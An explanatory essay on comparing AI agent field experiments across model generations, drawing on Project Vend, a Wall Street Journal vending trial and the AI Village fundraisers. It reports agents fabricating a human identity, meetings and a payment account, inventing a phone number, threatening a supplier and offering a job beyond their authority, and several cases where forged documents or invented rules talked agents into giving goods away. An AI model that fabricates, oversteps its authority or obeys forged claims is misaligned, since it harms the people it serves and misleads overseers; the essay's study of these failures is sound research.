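# Repeating AI Agent Field Experiments with Newer Models to Track Change

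## What is repeated, and what a comparison between models requires

Four AI agents began raising money for charity in April 2025 and collected $1,984 over 30 days (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). A year later the organisers gave the same goal to newer, more capable agents, which raised $510, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026).

Both fundraisers took place in the AI Village, a project that gives several agents their own computers and internet access and streams what they do. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, rejects the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers. She is very likely right, but the two totals could not show which models were better. If the newer agents had raised $4,000, the same reasons for doubt would have applied, but fewer people would have looked for them.

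Other groups have run similar experiments more than once. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, have had Claude run an office shop in more than one phase. The Alpha Arena competition has let models trade with real money over several seasons. Andon Labs also maintains Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that many successive models have run.

### Agents, scaffolds and field experiments

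A language model takes in text and produces text. In the terms of Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, it has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act on its own. An agent is a model inside a loop. Software shows the model the current state of affairs, the model picks an action, the software carries the action out and adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again until the task ends or the time runs out. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this work: the instructions, the tools, the memory, any helper agents and the loop itself. (Some authors write "harness", often in a narrower sense.)

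The office shop shows how much a scaffold can contain. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent was told that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web for products, email wholesalers and request physical labour by email, set prices at the checkout, and talk to customers on Slack. It also had a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once. Changing any of these instructions or tools could change the shop's profit, even with the same model.

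The scaffold affects how an agent behaves as well as how capable it is, because it selects the model's input and turns its output into actions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) therefore argue that a model's answers about hypothetical scenarios poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do, though they concede that the evidence is still preliminary. If they are right, results from one scaffold may not carry over to another either.

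In a field experiment, an agent deals with real people, money or websites, and the experimenter controls only part of the setting. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related class of tests by five features: a live setting, work that would take a person days or weeks, one task or very few, human help with incidental obstacles, and a close reading of the agent's logs instead of a single score. The paper treats these features as a rough pattern, and some of its examples ran in a closed environment.

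A run is one complete attempt by an agent, and a single run mostly shows that something can happen. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". A re-run repeats an earlier trial with the same kind of goal and a newer model. Re-runs across successive model generations might show a trend, such as a failure becoming less common or a habit getting worse. Tekofsky says one purpose of the Village is to track when new models overcome the failures of old ones.

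### Autonomy, robustness and propensity

Money raised or profit earned is the easiest result to compare. Three other properties matter more for judging how far people can trust an agent, and each needs a definition that makes it countable.

Autonomy is how much of the work an agent does without human help or correction. An obvious measure is the number of human interventions per week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar measure for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. These changes should not be attributed entirely to better models. Across Claude Code's users generally, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic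 suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product all played a part.

The count also depends on which interventions researchers include. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple phone app and take it through Apple's review for the App Store. People stepped in five times. The researchers attributed four of the interventions to required human approvals and a software crash, and only one to the agent, though they noted that how to treat the crash was a judgement call. Someone who repeated the exercise and counted every intervention could report a large loss of autonomy even if the agent had not changed.

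Robustness is how well an agent keeps to its task when people try to mislead it or something unexpected happens. For attempts to mislead, the natural measure is the share that succeed: if customers try 40 times to talk a shopkeeping agent into an unjustified discount and get one 10 times, the share is 25%. For unexpected events, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio,

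$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{success rate under disturbance}}{\text{success rate under normal conditions}},\ 1\right)$$

where the disturbance might be a tool that times out, a database that returns its columns in another order, or a rewording of the instructions. They deliberately leave out attacks by people, so the ratio covers only the accidental half of robustness. Across 15 models they found that overall reliability, of which robustness is one component, had improved only a little while success rates rose. A more capable model is therefore not automatically a more robust one.

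In a field experiment, the manipulation attempts come from customers. This makes the attempts realistic but hard to compare between models, because customers who remember which tricks failed on the old model can try better ones on the new one.

Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it has several options, as distinct from what it is able to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon but refrains. Dishonesty can be measured as the number of lies per opportunity to lie. If an older agent negotiates with 5 suppliers and lies to 2 of them, and a newer agent negotiates with 50 and lies to 10, the number of lies rises fivefold but the rate halves, from 40% to 20%.

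Even a rate can mislead. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that such figures depend on the mix of situations in the test and often confuse propensity with capability. For example, a model too weak to think of a profitable lie will look honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether agents choose dangerous actions, gives every agent tools that simulate the dangerous capability. This lets it measure the choice separately from skill, but a real shop has no such tools.

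The App Store trial shows why one observation is not enough. The agent asked for help when it could not find its login credentials, but it made up a phone number when Apple's form required one. Anyone who had seen only one of these episodes would have misjudged what the agent does when it lacks information.

### Five sources of difference between two runs

Whatever the measure, its value in a given run depends on the model, the scaffold, the environment, the people involved and chance. In symbols,

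$$Y = f(M, S, E, P) + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $M$ the model, $S$ the scaffold, $E$ the environment (prices, websites, markets, platform rules), $P$ the people and $\varepsilon$ the part due to chance. Someone who compares an old model $M_1$ with a new one $M_2$ wants to know

$$f(M_2, S_1, E_1, P_1) - f(M_1, S_1, E_1, P_1)$$

that is, what the new model would have achieved in the old circumstances, less what the old model achieved there. A re-run in new circumstances never observes the first of these terms. The difference between two runs belongs to the model only if the scaffold, the environment and the people stayed the same or someone has accounted for the changes, and only if the difference is larger than chance would produce.

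The most systematic evidence on the scaffold comes from Wiedmann and colleagues, who set agents four scientific tasks. They varied how much the agent knew about the task, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the instructions asked it to check its work, how much time it had, and which model it used. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each task, for a total of 8,640 runs. On the three tasks that allowed the comparison, changing the information given to the agent moved the score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between identical runs, while changing the model moved it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. The models were three sizes from a single family, Qwen3.5, so moving to a much later model generation could well have a larger effect. Still, adding a few paragraphs of instructions can affect the score as much as changing the model.

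The influences also interact. Extra time raised the scores of the largest model and lowered those of the two smaller ones. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another developer, time overtook information as the strongest influence. So an unchanged scaffold may suit the old model and hold back the new one. A bridge run, such as the old model in the new scaffold, helps separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

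The environment changes even when researchers don't alter it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the information available to an agent with internet access keeps growing, and they conclude that the same test a year later is no longer comparable. The later agent might, for instance, find a published account of the earlier attempt. Novelty also wears off, since an AI-run fundraiser, as Tekofsky notes, can be the first of its kind only once.

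The people in these experiments are customers, donors, suppliers, viewers and the experimenters. Their number, their mood and what the rules allow them to do can change. In the first fundraiser, members of the public could talk to the agents in a shared chat room, but the organisers had closed the chat to the public by the second.

Most write-ups describe one run, which makes it easy to underestimate the role of chance. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional software, includes a task on which the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Small early differences compound, because an agent that makes a mistake in the first hour faces a different task in the second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs for each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending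 on the run. Each of those scores is an average over the whole set of problems, which reduces the effect of chance, but an experiment with a single shop or fundraiser has no such averaging.

In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration, so two runs of the same configuration typically differed by nearly three quarters as much as two runs of different ones ($\sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73$). If single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $n$ independent runs of each model, this falls to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so halving the noise takes four runs of each. Few groups can afford that when a run lasts weeks, a problem that *Transect* (2026) identifies in long agent evaluations generally.

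Running an agent for longer does not make up for the missing repetitions. Each model in the AI Village has one instance with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of interface errors in its notes and then treated its next misclick as another system fault. She could not say whether a fresh copy would have done the same. Thirty days of running one such agent are therefore closer to one observation than to thirty. Kapoor and colleagues accept that in open-world tests generally, variation between runs can exceed the differences between agents, so the tests are better for showing what an agent can do than for ranking agents.

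### Three kinds of repeat

The cases differ in which of the five sources they let move.

In some repeats, the experimenters set the same goal in a changed world. The charity fundraiser is the clearest example, and the trading seasons are similar because market conditions never repeat exactly. To make the fundraisers more comparable, the Village's organisers asked the new agents to do the same again and kept most of the Village's other agents out, because the original team had only four members. But they could not recreate the internet or the public of 2025. In repeats like this, the headline total is probably the least informative result, and the logs of what the agents did are more useful.

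In others, a newer model runs the same kind of business in a harder setting. The office shop went through successive phases, and Andon Labs later moved from vending machines to a store and a café. Experimenters have good reason to raise the difficulty, because they learn little from a task the model already does easily. But they usually improve the scaffold as well. Anthropic reported after the first phase of the shop that Andon Labs had already given the agent better tools. A better scaffold raises the new model's results and a harder task lowers them, and nobody knows how far these effects offset each other. Profit can therefore fall even if the newer model is more capable, or rise without any improvement in the model.

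The most tightly controlled comparisons put a new model into the same simulation as earlier ones. Vending-Bench simulates the market in software, so experimenters can start every model from the same position and keep the environment, the simulated people and the scaffold constant. They can also average out chance over several runs. The simulation is less realistic than a field experiment, and Anthropic presented the office shop as the next step after Vending-Bench, to see how the simulated results carried over to the physical world. A model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently as a result. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a minor problem for tests of capability, since a model that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the simulation. It is a serious problem for tests of propensities, because a model that behaves honestly in what it takes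 to be a test may not do so elsewhere.

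## An office shop run by Claude: Project Vend, phases one and two

Project Vend was a field experiment with real customers, stock and money, but its organisers simulated part of the supply side, where the agent's mistakes might otherwise have reached outsiders. In the first phase, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

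### Phase one: about a month with Claude Sonnet 3.7

The shop was a small refrigerator in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius, and Anthropic's staff were the customers. The Decoder describes a chart of the shop's net worth that runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

The agent did some of the work well. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. Staff started trying to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, but it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

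But the shop lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others followed. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking their cost, bought many of them and sold them at a loss. This cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April, according to Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?*.

The agent also gave up revenue through discounts. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes over Slack, and many others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru,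 a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.

The agent also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an invented account on Venmo, a payment app. And at the end of March it began to claim that it was human. It first described a conversation about restocking with a woman called Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote notes of a meeting that never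 happened, in which security had supposedly explained everything as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to selling snacks. Anthropic could not say what had triggered the episode, but noted that the agent had discovered that parts of its setup were staged. For example, its messages went through Slack, not through email as it had been told.

Anthropic thought many of the mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, and the discounts from Claude's training as a helpful assistant. It saw better scaffolding and better models as ways to improve Claude's shopkeeping, and phase two used both at once.

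### Phase two: two newer models in a different shop

The second report appeared in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 ran the shop at first and Sonnet 4.5 later, but much more than the model changed.

| Part of the set-up | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Requests for new products | The agent could quote a price straight away | The agent had to check price and delivery time with its research tools first |
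| Customer records | The agent's own notes | Software for tracking customers, suppliers and orders |
| Stock list | Purchase cost not always in view | Purchase cost always in view |
| Web access | Search | Better search, plus a browser for checking suppliers' sites |
| Payment | Self-checkout and Venmo | Also payment links, so that customers could pay before the agent ordered |
| Other tools | None of these | Reminders and feedback forms |
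| Agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a merchandise agent |
| Sites | One refrigerator in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York, one in London |

Anthropic also rewrote the agents' instructions more than once. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add defences against manipulation, and a human was still involved in every purchase because the agent still had no access to a payment interface. Anthropic acknowledges that "there is not a completely clean demarcation between phases", because it kept changing the set-up throughout. A figure for the whole of phase two therefore averages over two models and several scaffolds.

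The main result is that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. This is a real improvement over phase one, but the chart behind it combines all locations, and combining locations makes losing weeks rarer even if no single shop gets better. Suppose that each machine earns $\mu$ in an average week with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, that weekly results follow a normal distribution, and that $k$ machines do so independently. The chance that the business as a whole loses money in a given week is

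$$P(\text{loss}) = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{k}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, one machine loses money in 31% of weeks and four machines together in 16%. The real effect was probably smaller, since the same agents ran all the machines and would have repeated their mistakes across them. Still, some of the losing weeks may have vanished because Anthropic opened in New York and London.

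Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer promised waits, both of which were more realistic. The merchandise agent, Clothius, also did well, which the company attributes partly to a clear division of labour, with one agent designing T-shirts and stress balls while the other sold food and drink. Clothius made a profit on some tungsten cubes, the product that had hurt the shop most in phase one. This reversal was partly due to equipment, since making a profit became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and stopped paying others to engrave the cubes.

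### Fewer discounts, more refunds

The CEO agent, Seymour Cash, had the job of stopping the giveaways. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team (the staff who look for ways to make its models fail), describes a colleague who got $200 out of the shop by claiming that the agent had already promised him a discount. Such tricks were common in the early days. The CEO agent could set the shopkeeper targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and the two agents discussed prices in a Slack channel of their own. One of the CEO's messages set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter and banned prices below a 50% margin. (It also got the remaining gap to the target wrong by about $64.)

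After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Someone who had tracked only discounts and giveaways, the obvious measures after phase one, would have wrongly concluded that the shopkeeper had learned to refuse customers. The CEO refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat a customer leniently but approved about eight times as many.

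Whether the shop gave away less money overall depends on figures that the percentages leave out. Let $D$, $G$, $R$ and $C$ be the revenue the shop used to lose through discounts, giveaways, refunds and credits. If the average value of each kind of concession stayed the same, the total loss changed by

$$\Delta L = -0.8D - 0.5G + 2R + C$$

With these four percentage changes, a shop that used to lose $500 to discounts and $100 to each of the other three categories would lose $650 instead of $800. If refunds and credits had originally cost it $200 each, the same changes would raise its losses from $1,000 to $1,150. Anthropic points out that a refund or a credit forgoes all of the revenue, while a discount forgoes part of it. It suspects that the business may have become profitable in spite of its CEO.

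Sales volume matters too, because the reported changes are in the number of concessions. If sales doubled over the period, the tripling of refunds would mean that refunds per sale rose by only 50%, and discounts per sale would have fallen by 90%. Some refunds will also have been justified, for instance when an order never arrived. Measuring the total value of all concessions as a share of sales would avoid most of these problems.

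The shift happened because Claudius still tended to please customers, and the new rules discouraged only one way of doing so. Its supervisor, Seymour Cash, could not correct this tendency because it ran on the same model and shared it. Anthropic says the two agents had many of the same blind spots. A second agent built on the same model is therefore a weak check on the first, at least for failures that come from the model.

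It can also cause failures of its own. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic links this to a pattern it had already described in its documentation for the Claude 4 models. This could not have happened in phase one, because the shopkeeper had no other agent to talk to. Firmer instructions eventually stopped the conversations.

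### Honest customers and dishonest ones

The phase two shop was much better than the phase one shop at serving customers who simply wanted to buy something. It found items reliably, set prices that left a margin and completed its sales. It did less well with customers who wanted to fool it, as three incidents from Anthropic's report illustrate.

In the first, an engineer asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The CEO agent was enthusiastic and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. This would have committed the shop to a bet on the price of onions. It would also have been illegal under the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958. Neither agent noticed, and the CEO cancelled the deal only when another employee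 told it about the law.

Next, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. The shopkeeper proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway.

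The third incident happened while staff were voting on a name for the CEO agent. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and the shopkeeper believed this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", the shopkeeper announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO, and the organisers had to intervene to install Seymour Cash.

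The onion contract and the job offer happened because an agent acted without checking the law or the limits of its authority. The vote, like the $200 discount, happened because an agent believed a false claim. A person had to fix each of these failures. Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, both for physical work such as stocking shelves and for getting out of situations like these. It does not say how often people had to step in to fix such situations in either phase, so the reports do not show whether the agents became more autonomous.

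They also don't give a rate for robustness, and customers' behaviour makes the comparison worse. Anthropic says the shop's finances improved partly because staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Fewer attempts can make a shop look more robust even if its agent is just as easy to fool. If customers try 40 times in one month and succeed 10 times, then try 8 times in a later month and succeed twice, successes fall by 80% but the success rate stays at 25%.

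The mix of attempts also changed. Many people who stopped asking for discounts moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. People who keep trying after months of practice are probably better at it than the average customer in the first week, which would raise the success rate even as the number of attempts falls. These two effects work in opposite directions, and without a log of attempts nobody can separate them from a change in the agent. Anthropic noticed that testing had slowed and looked for new testers.

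### The Wall Street Journal trial

Staff in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried the set-ups from both phases. Stern (2025), the columnist who hosted the machine, described the result in December 2025 in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The trial began in mid-November and lasted three weeks. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touchscreen, and it had no sensors or locks. Stern stocked it herself and logged what was inside. The Hebrew version of the article, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, adds that the agent started with $1,000. At first a human had to approve each order, but later the agent could make single purchases of up to $80 without approval.

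The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of people were in its Slack channel. Then the Journal let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, tried to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and after more than 140 messages it announced a day of free goods. The AI Incident Database preserves part of the announcement, which invited customers to take part in research on market behaviour. Another, Rob Barry, then cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Around the same time it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some bottles of wine, all of which went to staff for free. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a human probably approved that purchase, unless the limit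 did not apply.

After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent. The CEO ended the free promotion, and for a while the shopkeeper turned down price cuts and unusual orders. Long then returned with two forged documents. One purported to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the newsroom. The other was a set of minutes in which a fictitious board suspended the CEO's powers and all for-profit sales. The shopkeeper told the CEO, and after the two agents discussed it, the CEO accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

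Press coverage was unclear about which version did what. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, attributes the PlayStation and fish purchases to Anthropic's newest model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* attributes the loss of over $1,000 to the full three weeks. In the account To Vima carries, both the purchases and that loss came in the first week, under the oldest of the Project Vend models. The original headline mentions a loss of hundreds of dollars, perhaps because Stern later returned the PlayStation. There is no separate figure for the second version's losses, so the two versions cannot be compared financially.

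The trial was closer to a fair test than the office phases, because both versions faced the same newsroom and the same machine within a single month, and the customers had not grown tired. But it was not a controlled comparison. The CEO agent arrived together with the new model, so even if Sonnet 4.5 had done better, the trial would not have shown why. Sonnet 4.5 also came second, so it met journalists who had already spent a week learning how to defeat the shop, and it took over a business where everything was free and the money was gone. It had about two weeks to fail, while its predecessor had one. The extra time may matter a good deal, because Anthropic and Andon Labs suspect that the agent lost track of its instructions as its context window (the text a model can take in at once) filled up with conversation. Each version also ran only once.

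The effort each deception took gives a little more evidence of how the two versions differed. An invented rule was enough to make the first version cut its prices to zero, while the second was fooled by a forged company document and forged minutes. Graham told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. That may be right, but Long was also a more practised attacker by then, and nobody recorded how many simpler tricks the second version had resisted before the forgery worked.

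In both versions the agent acted on an unverified claim of authority. A human shop manager who received such minutes would have called someone to check them. The agents discussed the forgery in their private channel, but the CEO was no better than the shopkeeper at judging the documents. A rule that only a named person at Andon Labs can change the shop's purpose might have prevented the coup with either model.

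### How much the model upgrade explains

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits the profits to both the new models and the new tools, and their effects are hard to separate. An agent that has to look up costs before quoting a price will sell fewer cubes at a loss, whichever model it runs on. But the model may have affected whether the procedure worked. Sonnet 3.7 abandoned its own decision to end discount codes within days, and it might have dropped a checking procedure in the same way. Anthropic would have needed a bridge run of Sonnet 3.7 in the phase two shop to settle this, and it reports none. Comparing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 within phase two might have been more informative than comparing the two phases, since the shop changed less, but Anthropic gives no separate results for the two models.

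The failures that persisted are better evidence about the model upgrade than the successes, because interpreting them doesn't require separating the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Anthropic gave the shop newer models, better tools, stricter instructions and a supervisor, all meant to help, and people could still talk the agents into things with a false claim or a forged document. If all these changes together did not end the gullibility, the model upgrade alone very probably would not have ended it either. The persistent failures don't show how much less often the newer models gave in, and the difference might be large.

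The claims to be human, by contrast, may have been particular to Sonnet 3.7. During the Journal's first week, Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because the agent had said it had left some there for her, which resembles the promise to deliver snacks while wearing a blazer. Stern reports nothing similar from Sonnet 4.5. Two episodes with the old model and none in about two weeks with the new one could reflect either improvement or luck.

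Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, was saying the Anthropic machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". In a separate trial at the magazine Fortune, another Andon agent rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead. The refusal may have had more to do with the goods than with the letter, since the editors had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, and Sonnet 3.7 had already refused sensitive orders in phase one. It is therefore not clear evidence of progress since the boardroom coup.

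## A charity fundraiser run in 2025 and again in 2026

The office shop's customers eventually got tired of testing it, which made the agent's work easier. In the AI Village, the agents depended on donations from the public, so the same loss of interest made it harder for them to raise money.

The Village grew out of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, to give 100 agents a computer each and stream what they did. AI Digest, the charity that runs the project, started with four agents, a shared chat and a common goal. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the agents see their computers through screenshots and act by clicking, typing, running commands or writing in the chat. About every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write down what to remember. The agent then starts a new session with only its notes, which carry over from one goal to the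 next.

### Spring 2025: four agents and a chat full of viewers

The first fundraiser began on 2 April 2025 with Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. According to AI Digest's timeline, the organisers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 on 15 April, o1 with o3 on 16 April, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April. Seven models therefore contributed to the 2025 result, and only Sonnet 3.7 took part throughout. The agents ran for about two hours a day, for a total of 66 hours according to the timeline. The 30 days in Tekofsky's recap are the days on which the agents ran, while the campaign lasted 38 calendar days, until 9 May.

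The agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, based on cost-effectiveness estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to the first charity. Sonnet 3.7 did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good cost-effectively. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers never worked out, and Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot. According to AI Digest's summary, several agents typed email subjects into the recipient field.

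Viewers could write in the chat, and they both distracted and helped the agents. They got the agents to play Wordle, plan a trip to Warsaw and build an arcade game. But when Sonnet 3.7 wrote a thank-you email to a donor at a made-up address, a human had to explain why the email would never arrive.

The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, which headlines round to $2,000. The amounts on Claude Sonnet's two donation pages, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* and *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, add up to $1,983.26, so the total is accurate to within a dollar. The agents' final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed 17 supporters for one charity and nine for the other, and a combined target of $7,000.

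### April 2026: the same instruction, a different Village

On the first anniversary, the organisers quoted the old goal to a new team of agents and asked them to repeat it. The team started with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days. The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors. Their main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, opened under the name Claude Opus 46 Model, shows $505. The other $5 probably came through the charity's own donation page, which the agents were also tracking.

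Tekofsky says the organisers aimed for a similar number of hours in both years. The 2026 campaign covered 17 weekdays, which makes 68 hours at the Village's usual four hours a day, close to the 66 hours of 2025. But AI Digest's page for the goal lists 93 hours, which would mean about five and a half hours a day.

| Condition | 2025 | 2026 | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choose a charity together and raise as much as possible | The same, plus advice to pick a well-known charity | Nearly |
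| Number of agents | Four | Four, then six in the last days | Nearly |
| Running time | About 66 hours | 68 or 93 hours | Roughly |
| Calendar time | 38 days | 23 days | No |
| Agents' memory at the start | Empty | Notes from earlier goals | No |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No | No |
| Contact with strangers | No approval system yet | Only with the organisers' approval | No |
| Charity | Two recommended by GiveWell | Doctors Without Borders | No |
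| Agents' own target | $7,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Result | $1,984 from up to 26 donors | $510 from 17 donors | |

The organisers took care to match the number of agents, but this may have been one of the less important conditions. Tekofsky's review of 2025 describes a few trials in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone and typically did about as well as the whole Village had.

### Why the total fell

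Tekofsky attributes the fall in donations mainly to fewer people being keen to follow the agents in 2026, since followers gave most of the money in 2025. Most messages on the 2026 donation page are addressed to the agents, which fits this account. One donor calls them precious, and another congratulates them on their anniversary and includes a poem. If people give because they are fond of the agents, the total reflects how many fans the agents have and how fond those fans are at least as much as it reflects skill at fundraising.

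A smaller audience should mean fewer gifts, and there were fewer: 17 against 26. But the average gift shrank much more, from $76 to $30. The fall in the total splits into these two parts:

$$\ln\frac{510}{1984} = \ln\frac{17}{26} + \ln\frac{30}{76.3}$$

The first term on the right accounts for 31% of the fall and the second for 69%. (If some people gave to both charities in 2025, there were fewer than 26 donors, and the average per person fell even further.) So a smaller audience that gave as before would explain less than a third of the fall. The rest could be due to one or two generous viewers in 2025, or to people giving more to an agent they have talked to. The totals don't show which.

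Luck in who happens to give is unlikely to explain everything. If $N$ donors turn up independently and the standard deviation of their gifts is $c$ times the average gift, the total varies by a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c^2}{N}}$$

of its expected value. With $c = 1$ that is 28% for 26 donors and 34% for 17, which is too little to turn one total into the other except by a rare coincidence. With very uneven gifts, say $c = 2$, the fractions rise to 44% and 54%, and a fourfold gap becomes less surprising. The formula also leaves out luck in what the agents did, such as whether one post caught on.

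Closing the chat both hurt and helped the fundraising. It removed the viewers who had corrected the agents and probably some who would have donated, but it also ended the requests for Wordle and cat videos. Tekofsky thinks it did more harm than good, which is plausible given the donors' fondness for the agents, but nobody has estimated either effect. People still guided the agents, so Tekofsky overstates the change in adding that the organisers now see the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities". A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested building a game and objected that an automatic thank-you generator was misleading. The organisers intervened too, including to urge the agents to be more creative.

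By 2026 many people were using agents at work, and an AI asking for donations was less of a novelty, which can only have lowered the total. To measure this effect, the organisers would have needed a bridge run of the 2025 agents in 2026.

The agents also aimed much of their promotion at other AIs. Tekofsky says they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. The most extreme case was ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, where Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. AI readers rarely have money, so this effort lowered the total if it replaced appeals to people. The effort was not completely wasted, since one gift came from another Claude Opus 4.6 and the human it works for, who had met the Village's agents through their outreach. Another came from the person who had verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

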